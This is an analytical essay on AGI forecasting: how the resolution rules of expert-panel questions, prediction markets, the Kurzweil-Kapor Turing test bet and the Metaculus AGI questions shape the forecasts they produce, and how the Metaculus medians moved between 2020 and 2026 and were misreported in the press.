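The scoring system gave forecasters little reason to consider Bostrom's age. Nobody could wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so the tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. This rewards forecasters for matching the forecasts of other skilled forecasters, instead of for predicting how the resolution mechanism will settle the question. If everyone else ignores Bostrom's age, the best strategy is to ignore it too.

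Teams paid more attention to the mechanism on the four-condition question. One thought that a developer with a very capable system might not bother to show that it could win Montezuma's Revenge. Another pointed out that researchers might choose a different game, which would leave the question unresolved. A third noted that AGI could wipe out humanity before anyone ran the tests. People seem to think about who would run a test when the test is odd, but the teams didn't ask what Bostrom would accept when a question named him.

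Journalists and researchers have since treated the answers to both questions as the superforecasters' view of AGI. Henshall (2024), in *When Might AI Outsmart Us?*, described the Bostrom question accurately to readers of TIME, but then said the superforecasters put AGI at 2070 when comparing them with other groups. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* used the four-condition question and reported a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. It described the question's definition as the same as Metaculus's, but the definition matches neither Metaculus question exactly. The follow-up survey found only a 13% chance by 2070.

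### A panel that predicts its own verdict

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament and now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. In spring 2026 it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. It also asked when this would happen if it did.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

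The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of agreement by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. Multiplying the medians gives an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. Yet according to the heading above these results, most experts expect AGI before 2100 and the median forecast is 2050, with no mention of the condition or the panel's verdict. A footnote also describes AGI as a system that beats *top* human performance on most non-physical work, a different standard from the 90th percentile.

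The institute had made a similar mistake in 2025, when it asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why these are different. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. She expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if it is, and 20% of the time if it isn't. Her forecast for the panel's verdict should be:

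0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36

When the question asks for a percentage of panellists, the forecaster's best answer also depends on the scoring rule. If she expects 90% of them to choose "rapid" in one case and 20% in the other, her best answer is 36% if the rule squares her error and 20% if it doesn't. Few people would work this out during a long survey, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. The institute corrected its report after the criticism.

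Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, defended asking forecasters to predict the panel's answer because researchers can score that forecast, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. He also argued that someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what other experts will say. titotal replied that researchers can't tell from one answer what a forecaster believes about AI and what they believe about the panel. A forecast of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel but is unsure about AI, or from someone who thinks the panellists will answer at random.

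titotal's solution was to ask people what they believe about AI, and then ask a separate, scoreable question about the panel. This seems clearly better, because it keeps Karger's scoring and costs the respondents only one more answer.

The panellists probably answered the 2026 question as if it were about AGI itself. A panel that started in 2025 would have to keep voting for decades to reach the verdict they predicted. An 80% forecast leaves only 20% for everything that could prevent that verdict, including the panel disbanding, its members disagreeing, and nobody ever building AGI.

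### Waiting for a company to say so

A company's announcement is easy to check, so prediction markets often use it as a substitute for AGI. Accrue's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?* records $907,000 of trading on whether OpenAI or one of its representatives would announce that it had created AGI that year. OpenAI made no such announcement. In the next year's version, Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*, traders were selling "yes" shares for a tenth of a cent each. A share would pay a dollar if OpenAI made the announcement.

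Unlike the titles of those two markets, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* doesn't mention an announcement, although one by OpenAI would settle it too. In April 2026 it gave a 15% chance before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* accepts an official announcement by any company, public or private. The company has to say explicitly that it has AGI, and "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" don't count. On a literal reading, a start-up with ten employees could settle this market with a press release. The market could also stay open after a large company built AGI, if the company called it something else.

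The prices in the second market look more like forecasts of publicity than of technology. In June 2026 they implied a 64% chance of an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. That works out to about a one-in-three chance each year until 2029, falling to about 13% a year if none has come by then. It would be strange for the chance of reaching AGI in a given year to fall while AI keeps improving. The prices make more sense if traders think that companies willing to claim AGI will do so soon and that the rest may never. Thin trading could also explain the prices, since few people want to tie up money for years to correct them.

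Drew suggests in *When Will We Reach AGI*, an article for The Information, that such bets may hold clues to what people who follow AI closely expect. He also reports that companies are scrambling to stop employees from betting with confidential information. An employee who has seen a draft press release has a great advantage in an announcement market, even if she knows nothing about the model. When the price jumps, outsiders can't tell whether somebody has learned about a new system or a marketing plan.

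Traders in these markets discuss the resolution mechanism far more than the tournament teams did. Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI* was due to resolve at the end of 2025. One trader complained that it could resolve yes even if OpenAI claimed AGI only to get out of its contract with Microsoft. The market's creator had deleted their account, so traders also had to guess who would decide and how literally that person would read the rules. In a later copy of the page, one trader thought OpenAI's presentation of its o3 model's score on the ARC-AGI test might count as a hint.

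Comment sections attract arguments about rules, so we can't tell from them exactly how much traders think about AI itself. But the contrast with the tournament makes sense, because these traders would soon gain or lose play money on one unknown person's decision, whereas nobody will be scored against Bostrom's opinion in 2100. The mechanism is therefore a bigger concern when a question resolves soon and pays out on the result.

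### A bet that needs somebody to hold a test

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Both sides' stakes in the $20,000 bet go to charity, and the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers it.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on it or name someone, and together they choose the third member. The committee picks three judges and three human contestants. Each judge interviews the computer and the three humans by text message for two hours each, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. A session has at least three trials.

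The computer has to fool at least two of the three judges. The judges also rank the four contestants from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the humans.

Even a perfect imitator would pass a trial only about 56% of the time if each judge, unable to tell the computer from the humans, ranked all four at random and called only the lowest one a machine. Under the rule in Barnett's long Turing test, a perfect imitator would fail less than 2% of the time. The committee can decide how to combine several trials, and that decision could affect the result as much as a small improvement in the computer.

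Someone also has to enter a suitable computer. Kurzweil, the committee members and the foundation can call a session early, but a committee member who calls one has to find the money for it. The rules provide for a final session in 2029. If no computer has passed by the end of that year, for whatever reason, Kapor wins. One trader on *AGI When?* thought that nobody would train an AI to lie as well as the test requires, which "pretty much guarantees" that Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules. Another thought the most likely outcome was that one of the men would concede without a test.

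Forecasters have been more optimistic. In September 2025, the 524 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85%. In July, the probability on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* was 60%. The same Metaculus page shows a median forecast of April 2029 for Barnett's long Turing test, which implies only about a 54% chance that an AI passes it before 2030.

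Metaculus forecasters thought an AI was much more likely to pass the test with the harsher ranking rule. One sensible reason is that the bet has a committee, a foundation and a deadline, while Barnett's question depends on somebody organising a suitable test. Barnett also requires judges who are experts on AI's weaknesses, which Kurzweil's rules don't. But some forecasters may never have read the ranking rule, in which case 85% is too high.

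### Can a judge follow the spirit of a question?

The best argument for using judges is that question writers can't foresee how technology will change. Written tests become outdated or disappear, as the Loebner Prize did. A judge can disregard a faulty answer key or accept a better test. In 2002, Kurzweil and Kapor allowed for changes to their rules in case the rules proved unfair, unworkable or contrary to what Turing had wanted to measure. *Long list of AI questions* proposes a "resolution council" to settle AI questions that are too vague for ordinary criteria, provided its members are willing to do the work.

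In 2014, the organisers of a contest claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The bot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and gaps in its knowledge. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil had bet that a machine would pass, but he tried the bot, found it lacking and published the transcript. He also expected a long period of dubious claims. A market that paid out on the first announcement of a pass would have resolved yes that year, even though no machine was close to conversing like a human.

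A judge's standards can change over time. Someone who would have called today's chatbots AGI in 2015 may be used to them by now and require more. Standards can also fall if companies use the term "AGI" so often that it comes to mean any impressive product. A panel's membership changes as well, so a verdict in 2040 could differ from one in 2030 because different people were voting. Forecasters who expect these changes have to predict expert opinion, and a reader can't tell how much of their forecast is about AI.

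The expert panel's written definition limits this problem. It compares AI with the performance of professionals in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as workers get better with AI's help. Panellists still have to decide whether a system beats a good professional in *every* desk job, which nobody could test completely, but they would at least be disagreeing about the same claim. Having a judge apply a definition like this is probably better than relying on opinion alone or a fixed list of tests.

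Platforms could also ask for the three parts of the forecast separately. Careful forecasters already have to estimate them, and a reader who saw 80%, 60% and 80% would not mistake their product, 38%, for the chance of AGI.

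## How the Metaculus medians moved and how they were read

Most coverage of AI forecasts gives a single date, often the community median of one of the two Metaculus questions, Anthony's on "weakly general" AI or Barnett's on "general" AI. These medians moved decades earlier between 2020 and 2023, and have since moved later and earlier again by months or years at a time. Few people who quoted them explained what event the date was for.

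### The dates since 2020

The figures up to 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the later ones come from copies of Metaculus pages.

| Date of the reading | Anthony's question ("weakly general") | Barnett's question ("general") |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open |
| 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
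| Probably late 2024 | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 |
| Around New Year 2025 | 11 December 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | 4 April 2030 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Later in 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

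Some of the copies are older than the dates stamped on them. Metaculus counts everyone who has ever entered a forecast, so the count can't fall. The copy that gives 21 October 2027 lists 1,523 forecasters (Metaculus), so it must be older than the one from around New Year 2025, which lists 1,554 (Metaculus).

The last row comes from a listing with no reliable date. Its comment count shows that it is from after 20 June 2026 (Metaculus). It is almost certainly later than the July reading too, because otherwise the median would have had to fall by almost a year and recover within five weeks. It probably dates from after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

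A single date also doesn't show how unsure the forecasters are. In June 2026, the middle half of the forecast for Barnett's question ran from March 2029 to June 2041 (Metaculus).

### Better AI and later dates

The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, rose throughout this period. The table lists the best score at four points in time, each with the Metaculus median closest in date.

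| Leading model | Best score | Anthony's question | Barnett's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| o1, December 2024 | 142.3 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 167 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The median for Anthony's question kept moving later even though AI kept improving. Steady progress shouldn't move a median if forecasters expected it. Suppose they believe a system will qualify once the index reaches 180, and the best score is 150 and rising by 15 points a year. They will expect the milestone in two years. A year later the score is 165 and they expect it in one more year, so the date hasn't changed. The date changes only if the index rises faster or slower than they expected, or if they change their minds about the score a system needs.

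AI progress in 2025 and 2026 was mostly faster than people expected. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Most forecasters thought that METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate would reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and the best score was 94% by September. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

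These are all measures on which AI did especially well, and Todd notes that forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment so far. Still, if Metaculus users had similar expectations, the news between July 2025 and July 2026 should have moved the medians to earlier dates. Instead, the median for Anthony's question moved later by almost 16 months.

### A date that stays two years away

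ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) repeats the old joke that AGI is always 20 years away. A sensible forecaster could give that answer every year. If an event has a 3.4% chance of happening each year, however long people have already waited, its median date stays 20 years away until it happens.

More generally, if the yearly chance is constant:

yearly chance = 1 − 0.5^(1 / years until the median)

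If the event has the same chance of happening each year, the median moves one year later for every year that passes without it. The median moves because forecasters have learned that the event didn't happen that year, not because they have become more pessimistic.

On 18 July 2025, the median for Anthony's question was 2 May 2027, about 1.8 years away (Metaculus). This corresponds to a constant yearly chance of 32%. If forecasters had kept to 32%, the median a year later would have been in May 2028. It was 23 August 2028, which corresponds to 28%. On this simple model, the passing of a year accounts for about three quarters of the shift, and a slight loss of confidence accounts for the rest. In every reading from New Year 2025 to July 2026, the median was between 20 and 25 months away.

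The median date for Barnett's question moved later by only three months between August 2025 and July 2026. The yearly chance it implies rose from about 9.5% to 10.5%, so despite the later date, forecasters became slightly more confident that the event would happen in any given year.

The yearly chance needn't be constant, so we can also work out the effect of waiting from the forecasters' own probabilities. In July 2025 they gave the event a 25% chance of happening before 28 December 2025, a 50% chance before 2 May 2027 and a 75% chance before 9 May 2030. Linear interpolation between these points gives about a 36% chance before 26 July 2026. Once that date has passed without the event, only the other 64% remains, and half of it lies beyond the middle of 2029. On this calculation, forecasters who had learned only that the event hadn't happened yet should have moved the median about 26 months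 later, much more than they did.

That figure is probably too high. Some forecasters may think that a system has already qualified but Metaculus hasn't said so, so they have no reason to abandon the early dates. If half of the 36% belonged to such people, waiting would move the median about 13 months. Either way, waiting can explain most or all of the 16 months.

### Different forecasters and changing moods

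New forecasters can move a median even if nobody changes their mind, which may have mattered a lot in the early years. About 20 people had forecast on Anthony's question in early 2020, and The Decoder counted 747 in 2023, so the median's fall from 2050 to January 2026 is partly a comparison between a small group of early users and a much larger one.

Changes in who was forecasting matter less for the later period, because Anthony's question already had 1,663 forecasters in July 2025 and about 1,700 in June 2026. Suppose 100 people joined during that year and put all their probability on dates after the old median. If everyone counted equally, they would move the median only about four months. But Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, and many of the 1,663 may have entered a date once and never returned. The group that updates regularly could be much smaller, and the total doesn't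 show whether the people in that group have changed.

Forecasters' moods also changed. Around New Year 2025, the median for Anthony's question moved about ten months earlier and the median for Barnett's moved 28 months earlier. ABC Money attributes a shift to earlier forecasts at that time to enthusiasm about OpenAI's new reasoning models, o1 and o3. The timing is consistent with that explanation.

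Some of this enthusiasm had worn off by the autumn. Between 9 August and 30 October 2025, the median for Barnett's question moved 11 months later. In August, forecasters had put only 25% on the 27 months to November 2027 (Metaculus), so less than three months passing without the event removed little probability. By the same straight-line method as before, the passage of time accounts for at most about half of the shift. The rest looks like a change of opinion, but the median was back to September 2032 by March 2026.

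### Do forecasters follow the title or the criteria?

In mid-2020, before Barnett's question opened, one forecaster warned in an online discussion that the criteria for Anthony's question were quite different from any usual meaning of AGI, and that nobody knew how many people had read them. Another replied that most Metaculus users were used to noticing when a question's wording departs from its intent. This person also thought the Atari game was an important requirement, and that the question would be far from AGI without it.

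A similar dispute arose over a research report that quoted a Metaculus forecast. Its author thought the question implied a broader meaning of AGI but admitted that the criteria didn't state it. A critic wanted the report to be more careful because "AGI" suggests things that the criteria don't require. But the critic conceded that this depended on whether forecasters had followed the exact criteria or the general impression the question gives.

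At least some people go by the general impression. A later poll asked whether AGI was more likely than not by 2028 and linked to the definition in Anthony's question. One respondent admitted to reading only the poll question and using a personal definition. When asked about the linked definition, the same person thought 50% was fair, or perhaps too low. The poll wasn't on Metaculus and didn't score respondents, so they had less reason to look up the definition.

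One way to test whether Metaculus forecasters were predicting AGI in the ordinary sense is to compare their medians with a market on it. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, which describes a system that can perform any intellectual task a person can, stood at 14% in November 2025. The Metaculus median for Anthony's question was then 17 October 2027, so its forecasters gave "weakly general" AI a better than even chance before 2028. They weren't treating it as AGI in the ordinary sense, though the word "weakly" in the title might have been enough to prevent that.

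The comparison is less reassuring for Barnett's question. In October 2025 its forecasters gave roughly an 18% chance of a date before 2028, if we spread the probability evenly over the years before the lower quartile. The same method gives about 14% for June 2026, and the market was at 15% in May (Manifold). We would expect figures this close if people were forecasting "general AI" as they understood the title. But the match could also be a coincidence. Barnett's milestone is harder than ordinary AGI in that it includes the model car, but easier in that it includes no long project, and these differences might cancel out.

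The factors that users list as likely to change the date are also weak evidence that the questions have stopped measuring what forecasters care about. In October 2025 Metaculus displayed five factors for Anthony's question, and none mentioned any of its four tests. They included a Chinese attack on Taiwan, with 27 votes, and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, presumably a joke, with 22. The March 2026 copy of Barnett's question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* lists a collapse in AI funding and strong American regulation as factors that would make general AI arrive *earlier*. Either the voters or the display must have the direction backwards, so the list is probably poor evidence of how careful forecasters think.

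The sudden moves in the medians are better evidence of whether forecasters follow the criteria or the title. Those who follow a question's criteria should respond most to news about its tests, while those who follow its title should respond to any impressive model. The o1 and o3 models improved mainly on reasoning, which has little to do with Atari games or model cars. When they appeared, the time left until the median date shrank by about a third on both questions.

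The news in September 2026, by contrast, was that GPT-6 Astra did well at unfamiliar games and that somebody had reportedly tried it on Montezuma's Revenge itself. The undated listing is assumed to come from October.

| | Months to the median in July 2026 | Months to the median in October 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony's question, with the game | 25 | 11 | 57% |
| Barnett's question, with the model car | 75 | 49 | 35% |

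The median fell proportionally much more on Anthony's question, which includes the game, than on Barnett's, even if the listing comes from August or November instead. So at least some forecasters on Anthony's question seem to follow the criteria. But the time remaining on Barnett's question also fell by a third, although Astra hadn't assembled anything. Forecasters on that question may have thought that better AI would speed up robotics, or they may just have been impressed.

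Metaculus's separate question about Montezuma's Revenge, which has a much stricter 30-minute limit, complicates this. In November 2025 its 62 forecasters had a median of 29 April 2026 (Metaculus). Anyone who agreed with them and thought the game was the last obstacle should have expected Anthony's question to resolve by then, about 18 months before that question's median. Forecasters on Anthony's question must have disagreed about the game, seen the Turing test as another obstacle, or not considered the tests separately.

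Metaculus could settle much of the argument by showing the same criteria to two random groups of forecasters, with the event titled "general AI" for one group and "one system passes these four tests" for the other. If the medians differed, the title would be influencing the forecasts. Metaculus could also check how forecasts changed when it made each question easier by removing a condition. Forecasters who follow the criteria should have moved their dates earlier soon afterwards, while those who follow the title would have had no reason to.

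### What readers were told

Whatever forecasters have in mind, most readers get the date without the criteria.

| Where the median appeared | What readers were told | Were the criteria stated? |
|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, 2023 | "Human-like AI by 2026" | Partly, with mistakes |
| *Forecasting AGI*, February 2025 | General AI in mid-2030 | Yes |
| ABC Money, March 2026 | "Strong AGI extended to ~November 2033" | No, and it gave a different definition |
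| TechBullion, early 2026 | 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033 | No |
| Longterm Wiki, March 2026 | A forecast of when AGI will arrive | Only in the copied page, not in the summary |

The Decoder took more care than most. Its article mentions the SAT, the Atari game and the longer Turing test, and its opening sentence calls the system "weak", though the headline doesn't. But it also says that weakly general AI would have to do everything a typical college graduate finds easy. The criteria list only four tests that a typical graduate could easily complete. A graduate can also plan a holiday, look after a child and learn a job, none of which the question requires, so the article ends up describing something close to human-level AI. It also describes Barnett's system as assembling a car instead of a scale model of one.

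January 2026 then passed without human-like AI. The forecasters had given even odds that an easier event would happen by then, and the fact that it didn't is only weak evidence against them. But a reader who remembered the headline might conclude that they had been foolishly optimistic about human-level machines, which they hadn't predicted.

ABC Money lists the Metaculus date in a table that defines AGI as matching or surpassing human cognitive abilities across virtually all tasks. Barnett's criteria require much less in most respects, but they also require a robot, which the definition leaves out. The table also lists a prediction of 2026–2027 from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a range of 2040–2050 from academic surveys. The forecasters were using different definitions, but a reader would naturally take their dates as different answers to one question.

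TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) has a section on the lack of agreement about what AGI means, but doesn't explain which definition Metaculus uses. It reports that the platform's median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to 2033. If the 2070 figure comes from Barnett's question, the comparison is also flawed because three of that question's four conditions were added or changed after it opened. The article also gives 2040 as the date from the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, but the survey's date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047.

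*Forecasting AGI*, a blog post that Longterm Wiki has copied, presented the median properly in a few lines by setting out Barnett's conditions next to it and telling readers to look up more recent figures. That advice was as useful as the conditions, because the median date moved later by about two years within six months.

Dashboards that combine several forecasts make the criteria even harder to find. Averaging the two Metaculus medians from June 2026 gives a date in October 2030, which isn't a forecast of either event. If the average then moves earlier, a reader can't tell whether the cause was progress on an Atari game, progress on robots, or a new question added to the dashboard.

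### Can the changes help if the level is wrong?

Readers who misunderstand what Metaculus is measuring might still learn something when the median moves, but only if their error stays about the same. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy can still show whether someone is losing weight. Here, though, the criteria and the forecasters changed, and the median also moves later as time passes without the event.

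The effect of waiting is the easiest of these to remove. A newspaper could track the probability that the event happens by a fixed date instead of quoting the median. The table gives this probability for Barnett's question, with 8 November 2030 as the fixed date and linear interpolation between the published quartiles.

| Reading | Median | Chance by 8 November 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2032 | about 41% |
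| October 2025 | June 2033 | about 36% |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | about 35% |
| Later in 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 50% |

A fixed date doesn't move further away as people wait, and the probability of meeting it gives a better sense of how much opinion has changed. After June 2026, the median moved 27 months earlier, but the probability for the fixed date rose by only 15 points. In June, forecasters had spread 25 percentage points over the almost four years before the median, or about half a point a month, so a modest change of opinion was enough to move the median by years.

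Sudden moves in the medians have been better signals than slow ones so far. Both medians fell around New Year 2025, when people were still unsure whether AI's faster progress would continue, and it did. The fall in 2023 correctly reflected a large advance in language models, even though the median date of January 2026 was too early. It would have been wrong to read the slow move to later dates between mid-2025 and mid-2026 as a sign that AI was slowing down. There have been only a few sudden moves, and we don't yet know whether the latest one will look as sensible. It also doesn't measure how far AI is from doing most people's jobs, because neither question covers that.
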